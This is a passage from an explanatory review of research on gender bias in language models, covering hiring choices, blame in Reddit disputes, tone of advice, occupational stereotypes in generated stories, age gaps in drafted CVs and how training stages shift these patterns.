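| Order of the candidates | yes | one small model switched from nearly all men to nearly all women |
| Judging ability or setting pay | yes | most models favoured women on ability and men on pay |
| Pay level of the job | yes, in small models | five of six chose women for lower-paid jobs after an adjustment |
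| Gender mix of the job | yes | mixed |
| Size of the model | partly | no clear relationship |
| Date of the model | partly | the only 2023 model favoured men, and most later ones favoured women |
| Job advert alone or full CVs | no | unknown |

The lack of CVs may explain why the small models in the Indian study varied so widely, from 18% to 93% women. When gender is the only information a model has about two people, even a slight preference can decide every case. Heilman's lack-of-fit theory predicts something similar for human judges. Testing this explanation would require giving the same models the same adverts with and without CVs.

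Small size alone does not make a model favour men. Gemma 2 9B favoured women in both the Indian study and Rozado's, where larger models were no less biased than smaller ones. Models that reasoned longer before answering were no less biased either.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's age explains which gender it favours. Gao and colleagues found a similar shift in how models treat Black and white applicants. They suggest that early models copied the racial bias in their training text, that alignment training then led models to favour Black applicants, and that newer models are becoming neutral. They think the same training may also have shifted models towards women. OpenAI's models fit this pattern for gender, since GPT-3.5 favoured men and GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither. But the evidence that early models favoured men comes from a single model from 2023, and the models that Gerszberg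 and colleagues tested, most of them about as old, generally preferred to hire women. It is also uncertain whether newer models are becoming neutral on gender, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is much newer than GPT-3.5, still gave women higher scores in Japan.

In some studies, models' choices vary with the gender mix of the job. Rozado found a correlation of 0.48 between the share of women in a profession and how often models chose the woman, so the gender mix accounts for about 23% of the variation between professions. It cannot explain the overall preference for women, because models also chose women more often in male-dominated professions. In the Japanese study, the preference for women was strongest for secretaries and weakest for nurses, although most workers in both jobs are women.

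## Who is held responsible when something goes wrong?

Language models blame men more than women in private quarrels. For failures at work, the little evidence available shows almost no difference, although models tend to favour women slightly when they choose someone for a job.

### Two ways of siding with a woman

The most detailed evidence on quarrels comes from Sharma and colleagues' October 2026 study of the women-are-wonderful effect. The study used 11,270 conflicts described in posts on Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole. Each post involved one other person, and at least 70% of the forum's votes agreed on the verdict. GPT-4o rewrote the posts so that each had four versions: a man in conflict with a man, a man with a woman, a woman with a man, and a woman with a woman. Four models then judged whether the poster was at fault, alone or together with the other person.

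The four versions allowed comparisons in which only one person's gender changed. These comparisons can show separately whether a model is more lenient towards a poster who is a woman and whether it is harsher on a poster, of either gender, whose conduct affects a woman.

In one post, the poster refused to move near a partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to justify the rent and debt. All four models found the poster not at fault when both people were men, but three of the four blamed him when the partner was changed to a woman.

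The table gives the two effects as odds ratios, where a ratio below 1 means less blame and a ratio above 1 means more. The odds of blame are the probability that the model blames the poster divided by the probability that it doesn't.

| Model | Poster is a woman | Other person is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.48 | 8.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 9.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.74 | 3.46 |
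| Qwen-32B | 0.91 | 2.72 |

A ratio of 9.19 does not mean that GPT-5 mini blamed people nine times as often. When the poster was a man, it blamed him in 14% of posts if the other person was a man and 23% if the other person was a woman. The odds ratio for those two rates is only

(0.23 ÷ 0.77) ÷ (0.14 ÷ 0.86) ≈ 1.8

The larger figure estimates the effect within a single post, after adjusting for how much easier some posts are to condemn than others. Multiplying the odds by nine raises the chance of blame from 50% to about 90% in a borderline post, but most posts are not borderline. If the chance starts at one in a thousand, it stays below one in a hundred.

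Oddly, the other person's gender affects the model's judgment of the narrator more than the narrator's own gender does. This may be partly because a narrator who writes "I" reveals their gender only once or twice, while the other person is "he" or "she" throughout. When the other person was a woman, the models also rated her as more harmed, more reasonable and more deserving of sympathy, but less responsible for the conflict and less in control of it. These differences were all smaller than one point on a ten-point scale.

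Romantic relationships account for some of the effect. Changing one partner's gender also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one, or the reverse, and models may react to that. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romantic partners. The odds ratios for the other person being a woman fell to between about 2.1 and 4.2, still a clear effect. The leniency towards women posters remained significant in three of the four models.

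Llama's harsher verdicts when the person affected is a woman could also be read as too much leniency when that person is a man. The forum had blamed the poster in 44% of the posts where Llama began to do so once the other person was a woman, compared with 17% of the posts where Llama's verdict never changed. In many cases, then, Llama reached the forum's verdict only when the person affected was a woman.

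### Why 73% and 4.8% are both needed

Each post allows four comparisons, two that change only the poster's gender and two that change only the other person's. For GPT-5 mini, this gave 45,065 usable comparisons. The verdict changed in 4,828 of them, in women's favour 3,502 times and against women 1,326 times.

share of changes favouring women = 3,502 ÷ 4,828 ≈ 73%

net effect = (3,502 − 1,326) ÷ 45,065 ≈ 4.8%

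The share shows how one-sided the changes are, but it leaves out the 40,237 comparisons in which the verdict stayed the same. A model that changed only 100 verdicts, 73 of them in women's favour, would have the same share and a net effect of 0.1%. The net effect measures how much difference gender makes overall, but the same figure could come from a few changes that nearly all favour women or from many that partly cancel out.

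Models can rank differently on the two measures. Llama's changes were as one-sided as GPT-5 mini's, at 73%, but its net effect was only 2.4% because its verdicts rarely changed. Qwen-32B's changes were less one-sided, at 64%, but its net effect was the largest of the four, at 5.2%, because it changed its verdict in 19% of comparisons.

Some verdicts would have changed even if the gender had not. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the same text five times, about 7% to 10% of its verdicts differed from its most common one. Such random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so they mostly cancel out in the net effect but pull the share towards 50%. The 73% may therefore understate how consistently gender itself worked in women's favour.

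### The tone of the answer

A model's responses can assign two people equal blame but still lecture one and comfort the other. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator has clearly behaved badly. Language models wrote the scenarios without specifying gender, and other models checked them for hidden gender cues. Each scenario then became two first-person posts, one beginning "I am a man" and one beginning "I am a woman".

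The private scenarios cover controlling a partner's money, invading their privacy, emotional blackmail, mild violence and interfering with their life plans. The public ones include false accusations, disputes with strangers, and bullying or stealing credit at work. Ten models replied, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Gemini 3 Pro also scored the replies on six measures. The table shows the average score for men minus the average for women.

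| Measure | Private conflicts | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive words per reply | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| Therapeutic words per reply | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Severity, from 1 to 5 | +0.40 | +0.04 |
| Share of reply showing empathy for the narrator | −9 points | −4 points |
| Share of reply instructing or accusing the narrator | +14 points | +9 points |
| Full blame on the narrator | +23 points | +6 points |

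In private conflicts, all ten models judged men more harshly than women on every measure. GPT-5.4 put the full blame on 90% of the men and 68% of the women in these conflicts, compared with 78% and 76% in public ones. The difference in severity almost vanished in public conflicts, and three models rated women's conduct very slightly more severe.

The private scenarios changed the partner's gender along with the narrator's, because the man had a girlfriend and the woman had a boyfriend. The 23-point gap therefore combines harshness towards men with protectiveness towards women (Popular AI, 2026, *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?*). In the public scenarios, the other person had no stated gender, so the six-point gap is a better estimate of how much the narrator's gender matters, though an imperfect one because the kinds of conflict also differed.

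The same words may also describe different situations, since a man who grabs his girlfriend's arm is usually stronger than she is. A model could reasonably take that into account, but strength can't explain most of the gap, because the difference in full blame was smallest for mild violence, at 19 points, and largest for invasion of privacy, at 26.

Two checks reduce the concern about using Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. When GPT-5.4 scored the replies instead, the gaps had the same direction in 97.5% of cases. Three human readers also compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing the narrator's gender, and their majority verdict matched Gemini's 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the measure.

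### Harm to a woman and harm to a man

Other experiments support the idea that models are especially protective of women, though not all models are. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten models whether it is acceptable to abuse a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. They also asked about torture, and repeated each question 50 times. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

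Six of the ten models rated abusing a man as more acceptable than abusing a woman. GPT-5.5's ratings averaged 6.10 for a man and 1.04 for a woman, while those of Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the study, averaged 5.06 for a man and 4.79 for a woman. Three models gave the same rating whoever the victim was, with two always giving 1 and one always giving 7. The tenth model's ratings for men and women differed clearly for torture but not for abuse.

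GPT-5.5's striking scores come from 50 repetitions of one sentence, so they are weak evidence about other situations. "Abuse a woman" also brings domestic violence to mind in a way that "torture a woman" does not, which may be why the average gap was 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture.

Bolzoni and Capraro also cite research by Lam and Mesch on sentencing. Several current models recommended more lenient treatment for women than for men when the offence was violence against a partner, but not for other offences. The bias again seems strongest in intimate relationships.

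Even there, the size of the effect depends on the test. According to Popular AI, a paper from November 2026 found that in relationship scenarios, models assigned men only 0.16 points more fault than women on a scale from 0 to 7.

### Promotions and layoffs

If models simply favored women, they would choose women for promotions about as often as they chose men for layoffs. Rozado (2026) tested this with 20 models in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. In each of 24 scenarios, a model read documents about a man and a woman and had to choose one. It then chose again with the genders swapped.

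Twelve scenarios offered something desirable, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a place at an elite university. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. Women had a significant advantage in all but two scenarios, which concerned an organ transplant and priority for medical treatment.

In the other twelve scenarios, the models had to choose someone for a bad outcome, such as being laid off, evicted, arrested or blamed for a failed project. They chose the man 51.3% of the time. With nearly 24,000 decisions, that is statistically significant, but Rozado calls the effect mostly inconsequential. Relationship disputes were the only one of the twelve scenarios with a significant gap of its own, with the models blaming the man more often.

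One possible explanation is that models have a slight habit of naming the woman whatever the question is. Suppose this habit adds *h* points to the woman's share in every scenario, while a preference for women adds *f* points when the outcome is good and subtracts *f* when it is bad. Rozado's averages then give

*h* + *f* = 6.4 and *h* − *f* = −1.3

so *h* is about 2.6 and *f* about 3.9. In that case, the models would favour women in both kinds of decision, but the habit would hide most of the preference when the outcome is bad. Rozado did not test this. It is also possible that models look more closely at the documents when they have to harm somebody.

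The publisher's politics are unlikely to explain these results. Swapping the genders is a sound method, and a publisher trying to show that AI is biased against men would probably not have highlighted the near-equal results for layoffs.

### Moral blame is not judged incompetence

Most of these experiments test judgments about whether somebody behaved badly. After a failed operation or a lost match, people also judge whether the person is good at the job, and the two judgments can differ. A surgeon who operates drunk deserves blame even if they are brilliant, and one whose hand slips despite taking care may lose the next referral without deserving any blame.

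Low expectations can make people more forgiving. In *Female residents experiencing medical errors in general internal medicine*, an interview study, two women doctors in training reported sexism from male supervisors after an error. One felt that the supervisors found it almost normal for a woman to have made the mistake. Someone who expects a mistake may be less angry about it, but will hesitate to hand over the next difficult case. Similarly, if a model associates women with less control over events, its output may put less blame on a woman in a quarrel, but the same association would make a female surgeon seem less capable.

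The evidence on quarrels can be a poor guide to how people judge doctors. Sarsons found that after a patient's death, physicians cut their referrals to the surgeon more sharply if the surgeon was a woman. *Understanding Gender Biases and Differences in Web-Based Reviews of Sanctioned Physicians* reports that patients' online reviews were also much harsher on sanctioned women than on sanctioned men, some of whom still received glowing reviews. So a general tendency to think well of women does not protect women whose professional competence is in doubt.

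Models, too, may treat women and men differently when they assess performance. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, feedback on students' essays was more controlling when the cues were female and gave the writer more freedom when they were male. In GAMA-Bench, by contrast, men received more of the instructions. The essay evidence is weaker than the GAMA-Bench figures because it comes from a close reading of examples, but it suggests that models are not generally more lenient with women.

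### A failed project, a surgical error and a missed penalty

In one of Rozado's scenarios, the models read two performance reviews and decided which employee was more accountable for a failed project. They showed no significant gender preference. If Rozado's decisions were spread evenly across scenarios, each had about 2,000, enough to detect a split of roughly 54% to 46%, but a smaller bias could have gone unnoticed.

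That result differs from what some researchers assume about human workplaces. *Insidious Nonetheless* (2021), for instance, simulates a workplace where women are penalised more than men for failed projects and get more of the blame when a mixed team fails. But Rozado's models had a document about each employee. A manager who gives a model only two lines about a project and asks what went wrong might get a more biased answer.

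Work also came up in 1,027 of the Reddit posts and medicine in 745. The effects that Sharma and colleagues found were not clearly stronger or weaker in these posts, which suggests that the bias is not confined to the home. However, the posters were still asking whether they had treated somebody badly, not whether they had done a job well.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model assigns blame differently when a woman rather than a man makes the same surgical error. The closest is *Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?*, in which ChatGPT, Gemini and a Mistral model judged nine fictional cases of possible medical negligence, five times each. Their conclusions matched those of an expert panel in 86 of 135 answers. The study did not compare women with men. Adding gender to the cases would be easy, but the experiment would need many repetitions because a model's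 answers to the same case can vary. In one case, ChatGPT found fault twice and no fault three times.

A missed penalty is the case least likely to involve moral blame, because the player usually hasn't wronged anyone. The best evidence here is the test by Raj and colleagues, which includes a missed winning goal and found only small, inconsistent gender gaps in how models explain outcomes. A commentator can still blame the player morally by accusing them of showing off or not caring enough. A model writing that commentary might describe a woman's character more favorably than a man's without rating her shooting any higher.

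## Do models copy, exaggerate or reverse the stereotypes in human writing?

Language models do all three, sometimes in the same set of stories. Several models give women a far larger share of skilled jobs than women hold in real workplaces, but these models still write the fewest women into jobs that people think of as male. Whether that counts as copying, exaggerating or reversing a stereotype depends on what researchers compare the stories with.

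### Three yardsticks

Researchers compare model output with human text, human beliefs or workforce figures, which often differ. Suppose women are 30% of a country's surgeons, people guess 20%, and 10% of the surgeons in the country's novels are women. If 20% of the surgeons in a model's output are women, the output matches people's beliefs, but it understates the real share by a third and doubles the share in novels. The film scenes that Kazemi and colleagues collected also matched one standard of comparison but not another.

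In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?*, an article on gender bias in generated content, notes that some people call any unequal gender split biased. By that standard, a model that exactly matched the workforce figures would be biased in nearly every job. An equal split is a goal rather than a measurement of what people do, so comparing a model's output with it can't show whether the model exaggerates a human stereotype.

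In-Mind also points out that no census records character traits. Official statistics show how many surgeons are women, but not how many of those women are brilliant, hard-working or lucky. So for most questions about success and failure, researchers can compare a model only with human text and human beliefs.

### From word vectors to pronouns

Early work compared word vectors with workforce figures. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly the vectors associated an occupation with women and the share of its workers who were women. In 2018, Garg and colleagues extended the comparison to text from different decades of the twentieth century and found that the vectors shifted as women's share of occupations changed. Neither result shows whether the vectors exaggerated the differences between jobs, because a correlation stays the same if every association becomes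 twice as strong.

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, tested whether four models from 2023 exaggerated stereotypes. They wrote 15 sentences such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. Grammatically, "she" could be either person. They varied each sentence by swapping the two jobs and changing the pronoun, which made 60 questions. Each model answered every question three times.

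Only 5% of the models' answers mentioned that the pronoun was ambiguous. The models were on average 6.8 times more likely to pick the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to pick the stereotypically male job when it was "he". When the sentence named "Mary, the doctor" and "John, the nurse", they overrode the stereotype and identified the right person at least 97% of the time.

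Kotek and colleagues then compared the models' choices with workforce figures and with 2003 ratings of how male or female people consider each job. For "he", the choices followed the ratings more closely than the workforce figures. For "she", they followed both almost equally closely. The models also picked stereotypically female jobs for "she" more often than either measure would predict, and stereotypically male jobs less often. They did not confine "he" to stereotypically male jobs in the same way.

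Some of this exaggeration may come from the question format. In the census figures that Menz and colleagues used, 39% of doctors and 88% of nurses are women. If "she" is otherwise equally likely to mean either person, the chance that it means the nurse is

0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.39) ≈ 0.69

A model that always gives the likelier answer will pick the nurse every time, not 69% of the time, so its answers will look more stereotyped than the workforce even if its estimate is right. The models gave the same answer all three times in 90% of cases, which fits this explanation. But always choosing the likelier answer would exaggerate the stereotype for "he" as well, so it can't explain the difference between the pronouns. Whatever the cause, users who asked these models such a question would usually have got the stereotyped answer.

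### More women, in the same order

A model can change how many women it writes about without changing which jobs it considers most female. Here is an invented example with four jobs and two models, showing the percentage of women in each:

| Job | Workforce | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90 | 100 | 70 |
| Teacher | 70 | 95 | 90 |
| Lawyer | 40 | 80 | 10 |
| Carpenter | 10 | 35 | 40 |
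| Average | 52.5 | 77.5 | 52.5 |

Model A's average is 25 points too high, but it puts the jobs in the same order as the workforce does. Model B's average is exactly right and its order is wrong. Kendall's tau measures agreement in order by taking every possible pair of jobs:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Four jobs make six pairs. Model A puts all six in the right order, so its tau is 1. Model B reverses two pairs (nurse and teacher, lawyer and carpenter), so its tau is (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or about 0.33.

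Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* that ten real models resemble Model A. For each of 106 occupations, they asked each model 75 times to write the opening of a story about a named character with that job, and inferred the character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only five. The models often portrayed lawyers and emergency medical workers as mostly women, although the real professions are balanced or have slightly more men.

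The table shows five of the ten models. The last column is the average share of men in the stories minus their share in the US workforce, in percentage points.

| Model | Tau with workforce | Tau with 2003 ratings | Men, compared with workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.74 | −14.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.46 | −17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.57 | −19.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.64 | −19.5 |
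| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.56 | 0.64 | −29.2 |

All ten models wrote about too few men on average, and all ten ordered the jobs more like the ratings than like the workforce. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models reflect people's stereotypes more than real employment, but the difference is modest. For GPT-4o, a tau of 0.57 means about 78% of job pairs were in the same order as in the ratings, compared with 77% for the workforce. The largest difference, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, is about six points.

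The workforce figures were also less precise than the ratings. For example, people had rated "writer" and "author" separately, but official statistics combine them, so both got the same figure. That would lower a model's agreement with the workforce figures even if its associations matched the true shares.

Chen and colleagues converted the ratings, which run from 1 to 7, into percentages, so a job rated 5 became 67% male. This is another problem for the comparison of levels, because someone who rates a job 5 may find it fairly masculine without believing that two thirds of its workers are men. The order of the ratings is therefore more informative than the percentages.

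Neither tau nor the average shows whether a model exaggerates the *difference* between jobs. In the invented example, the gap between nurses and carpenters is 80 points in the workforce but 65 in Model A, so Model A has the same stereotyped order with a smaller gap. "Same stereotypes" accurately describes which jobs the ten models made most female, but it doesn't mean that the models stereotyped more strongly than people do.

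*Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* (Spillner, 2024) reports a similar mixture in 2,102 ChatGPT stories. Two thirds of the characters were women, although half the prompts were for stereotypically male professions. Nearly all the characters in stereotypically female jobs were women, a share that Spillner considers well beyond human bias. Many doctors were also women, but the stories followed the stereotype for some male jobs, especially manual ones.

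### Where women nearly disappear

Models write too many women in some kinds of story, but not all. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) compares six models with 1,327 people who completed the same sentence about a talking animal. In the version that people received, a bear, cat or other animal says it must go to the river. The sentence doesn't indicate the animal's gender.

| Gender of the animal | People | Models |
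|---|---|---|
| Female | 13.4% | 2.8% |
| Male | 39.8% | 31.6% |
| None stated | 46.7% | 65.6% |

The models wrote fewer male animals than people did, and far fewer female ones. Of the animals that had a gender, 25% were female in the human stories and 8% in the models' stories. By this measure, the models exaggerated a male default that was already strong in human writing.

The paper's headline figure, that models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal, is a little too high because it includes stories set on a farm, in a kitchen and in a shop, settings that people were never given. The ratio is 4.8 for the river stories alone. The human writers were readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, and may not be typical.

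The models also differed greatly in how often they gave animals a gender. Across all settings, GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals male and under 2% female, while OLMo 3, a small open model, made 12% male and 3% female and left the rest without a gender. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of female animals, at 3.8%.

GPT-4o was tested in both this experiment and the one on occupations. It wrote a higher proportion of women than the workforce contains when characters had jobs, but 14 males for every female when they were animals. In the stories that Masoudian and colleagues collected, models on average also wrote more male than female characters when the prompt mentioned no personality trait. A finding that a model "over-represents women" in one kind of text may therefore be reversed in another.

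Prompts that mention traits let researchers compare models' choices with human beliefs. Masoudian and colleagues found that the genders models chose matched psychologists' lists of masculine and feminine traits. Larger models matched the lists more closely, perhaps because more capable models have learned the stereotypes better.

### The same prompts, answered by people and by GPT-3.5

Counting characters doesn't show how a text portrays them. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz, 2024) compares portrayals in human and model writing. It pairs about 97,000 story ideas from a Reddit forum with the 272,600 stories users wrote in response and another 206,226 that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same ideas. GPT-3.5 is now outdated, but the human and model stories are unusually well matched.

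A program identified each story's main character and collected the words that described them or followed from what they did. Huang and colleagues then scored these words on six scales. The table shows women's average score minus men's, calculated from the published averages. Differences are in standard deviations across all the stories.

| Scale | Human stories | GPT-3.5 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Positive rather than negative | +0.05 | +0.13 |
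| Active rather than passive | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| In control | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Powerful rather than weak | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Words about appearance | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| Words about intellect | −0.04 | −0.07 |

In both sets, female characters were more positive than male characters but less active and less powerful, with more attention to their looks and slightly less to their minds. Huang and colleagues describe the human and machine biases as similar. The biases run in the same direction, but GPT-3.5's gap between women and men is wider on all six scales and about twice as wide for power. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the human and machine gaps differ significantly, and for control the difference is close to rounding error.

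All of these gaps are small. GPT-3.5's stories varied less than people's, so its gap in power is slightly larger when measured against the spread of its own stories, at about 0.19 standard deviations. Even so, in a random pair of its stories, one about a man and one about a woman, the man would be the more powerful character only about 55% of the time.

GPT-3.5 wrote more powerful main characters than people on the forum did, whatever the character's gender, but the gap between its men and women was wider. Its women scored 0.24 for power, well above the −0.38 of the men in the human stories but below the 0.39 of its own men.

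The wider gap might partly reflect differences in plot. GPT-3.5 usually kept the gender implied by the prompt, while human writers changed it more often. If prompts about men involved more battles and prompts about women involved more romances, GPT-3.5's characters would differ more by gender than the human writers' characters, even if it treated women and men alike within each plot. Comparing gender-swapped versions of the same prompt would settle this.

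### Younger women with less experience

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), published in *Nature*, offers the clearest comparison with all three yardsticks. It examines the stereotype that working women are younger than working men. According to the US census, there has been no clear age difference between women and men across the workforce since 2009.

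Women consistently looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. For celebrities, whose real ages are public, the gap was 6.5 years on the film site IMDb and 3.3 years on Wikipedia. Language models contain the same association. In GPT-2 Large, an early model from OpenAI, social categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories.

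Guilbeault and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT would apply this association to individual people by having GPT-4o mini write 34,560 CVs in June 2024. The CVs covered 54 occupations and used women's and men's names that were equally popular and suggested similar ages and ethnicities. The women were 1.6 years younger than the men in the same occupation, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience.

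ChatGPT exaggerates the age gap between men and women relative to the actual workforce, since the census shows no such gap. But the gap in its CVs does not seem to exceed what people publish or believe. In a separate experiment, participants who had not looked at pictures of an occupation guessed that its workers were 2.2 years younger if they thought of it as a woman's job. The gap in ChatGPT's CVs is smaller than that, and much smaller than the gap among celebrities. These comparisons are rough, since film stars aren't office workers, but they suggest that ChatGPT reproduces a human stereotype in a weaker form.

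ChatGPT then scored the CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants did better, and older men did best, although young women scored higher than young men. The effect was small. Each additional year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's, or a little over one point in 30 years.

The scores can't show how ChatGPT would rate a woman and a man with the same record, because it was scoring CVs that it had already written differently. In Rozado's experiment, which swapped the names on identical CVs, GPT-4o mini favoured women when it had to choose. The same model could therefore give a woman a weaker record when drafting her CV but choose her when comparing finished ones. People who supply their own dates and jobs would avoid much of the drafting problem, but those who ask for a complete draft might not notice the missing year of experience.

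### Warmth, empathy and competence

Alexandra Wölfle and Desiree Schmuck (2026) examined ratings, stories and images to ask whether ChatGPT is more biased than people about warmth and competence. According to Lee, in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?*, they found that ChatGPT shows larger stereotyped differences between women and men than human-made content does.

Lee doesn't give the size of the differences or separate warmth from competence, and that distinction matters here. If ChatGPT portrays women as even warmer than people do, it exaggerates a flattering belief that implies little about their work. But if it portrays men as more competent, women could lose credit for their successes. Eagly and colleagues found that US poll respondents have moved away from the belief that men are more competent, so a model whose output still reflected that belief would be outdated as well as exaggerating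 it.

Dai, Ma and Wu (2026) studied empathy, which is close to warmth, in *LLMs Amplify Gendered Empathy Stereotypes and Influence Major and Career Recommendations*. They gave people and six models one-line descriptions of a character, such as someone who tries to comfort a person who is crying, and asked whether the character was more likely a man or a woman. The models answered "woman" more often than people did for all three kinds of empathy in the study. For helpful acts described in English, the difference was about 43 percentage points.

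Such a large difference could arise even if the models haven't learned a stronger stereotype than people hold. As with the doctor and the nurse, a model that always gives the most common answer would turn a divided human opinion into a unanimous one.

The stereotype also affected the models' career advice. When a high-school student asked for help, the models ranked jobs that require empathy, such as nurse or kindergarten teacher, higher for women than for men. Dai and colleagues measured the models' career recommendations, not their predictions of how well the student would do.

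### Holding a job and being good at it

Most of these comparisons concern who has which job or who appears in a story. This includes the work on word vectors, pronouns, stories about 106 occupations, and talking animals. These comparisons provide no direct evidence on whether models exaggerate human beliefs about women's and men's success, because a model could make most of its lawyers women and still have them lose more cases than the men.

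The finding that models write too many women in skilled jobs may not hold when the character fails. In the experiment by Menz and colleagues, a large majority of GPT-4's surgeons were women, but only a small minority of its incompetent surgeons were. None of the studies of occupations specified success or failure in the prompt, so they can't show whether models would still write too many women when the character loses a case or an operation fails.

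The evidence on power, experience and competence is more relevant to the question. GPT-3.5 portrayed women as slightly less powerful than men, with a wider gap than in human stories, and GPT-4o mini gave women slightly shorter careers. Power and experience are strengths that may influence how readers explain a person's success, but neither study examined why anyone had succeeded or failed.

Comparing how people and models explain success and failure would require both to explain the same outcomes. The posts that Shi and Morstatter analysed could provide some of the human explanations, because people wrote them all and GPT-4o only labelled the gender of the person named as a cause. Its labels agreed with those of human readers in more than 90% of a sample. Researchers would need to select posts about achievement and have a model explain the same events. They would also have to decide whether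 to count what people write or what they see, since posts that named a male cause spread more widely.

The experiments on human judges allow a more controlled comparison. A researcher could give a model the stories that Disher and colleagues used, and see whether its answers on the slider from ability to luck differ between women and men by more or less than the eight-point gap in people's answers. For surgeons, Sarsons's records show both how physicians reacted to a patient's death and whether a death predicted further deaths. If a model lowered its rating of a woman more than its rating of a man after the same death, a researcher could compare that difference with the physicians' reactions and with the surgeons' actual results.

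## Where do these patterns come from, and what changes them?

A model's treatment of women and men could come from the text it first learns from, the alignment training that follows, or the wording of a particular request. Researchers have tested the effect of wording most thoroughly, because anyone can reword a prompt but few people outside AI companies can examine a model at each stage of its training. Most of the remedies they have tried also change the prompt rather than the model.

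### One model at four stages

OLMo 3 is an exception, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released the training data and a copy of the model from each stage of training. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter version for stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompts did not mention gender, so they used a second model to infer it from cues such as names and pronouns.

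| Stage | What the model learns from | Odds of a woman, compared with the base model | Share of women if the base model writes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | general text | 1 | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | examples of good answers | 2.31 | 70% |
| Preference training | pairs of better and worse answers | 2.77 | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning | tasks that a program can check | 3.14 | 76% |

In a job where the base model makes only 2% of the workers women, tripling the odds gives about 6%. Post-training can therefore add women to nearly every occupation without changing which ones have the smallest share of women. Male-dominated jobs such as carpenter and mechanic stayed the least likely to go to women, as Chen and colleagues also found in finished models. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports a similar result for expertise. Training models to follow instructions generally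 raised their expertise scores for people but left the order of demographic groups largely unchanged.

Post-training can't be the only reason OLMo 3 writes about so many women. In nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues first considered, the share of women was already higher in the base model's writing than in the US workforce. Some of the first jump, from the base model to the next version, may also come from a change of prompt. A base model can't reliably follow instructions, so it received an unfinished first-person description to continue, while the later versions received a request for a story. The later versions all had the same prompt, and the differences between them are small compared with their margins of error.

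A simple gender imbalance in the fine-tuning examples doesn't explain the increase either. Words for women and girls were only 7.7% more common than words for men and boys, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. But these counts can't show whether a small number of examples, such as stories about women engineers, had a large influence.

When the prompt stated the worker's gender, the base model portrayed women slightly more favourably than men, by 0.20 standard deviations. Post-training made the portrayals of both less favourable, but less so for women. It also made the stories about men considerably more varied, while those about women changed little. The gap in favourability therefore seems to have started in ordinary text, and post-training widened it.

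### Has alignment training overcorrected?

Researchers who find that models favour women often suspect that alignment training is the cause, but few have tested this. In Hoffstedde and colleagues' Japanese hiring study, the preference for women tended to be stronger in Western commercial models than in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3. They acknowledge that this comparison can't establish a cause, since the models differ in many other ways. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that a model may overcompensate when a question seems to invite a biased answer. Rozado lists several possible sources, which his experiments don't distinguish between, including the media and academic texts in the training data, the views of the people who write example answers, and new models learning from the output of older ones.

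*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* tested 16 dedicated reward models, which score answers during alignment training, and found no consistent preference for women. On a test of pronouns and occupations, six leaned towards men, four leaned towards women and six showed no clear preference. On another test, 12 preferred stereotyped sentences about gender and none preferred sentences that went against the stereotype. These results give some reason to doubt that alignment training consistently pushes models towards women, but they don't rule out overcorrection in ChatGPT or Claude, because companies may use different reward models for their own products.

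Some older evidence fits the idea that developers corrected some stereotypes more than others. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) gave three models sentences in the style of a young schoolchild, including spelling mistakes, and asked for a possible name, age and gender for the writer. The sentences formed 20 pairs, each with a stereotypically feminine sentence, such as one about ballet, and a masculine counterpart, such as one about football. They gave the models each sentence ten times.

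Fulgu and Capraro scored a girl as 1, a boy as 0 and a non-binary child as 0.5, then measured how far the answers were from the stereotype:

index = average of |stereotyped answer − model's answer|

The index is 0 if the model always follows the stereotype and 1 if it always does the opposite.

| Model | Masculine sentences | Feminine sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.535 | 0.050 |
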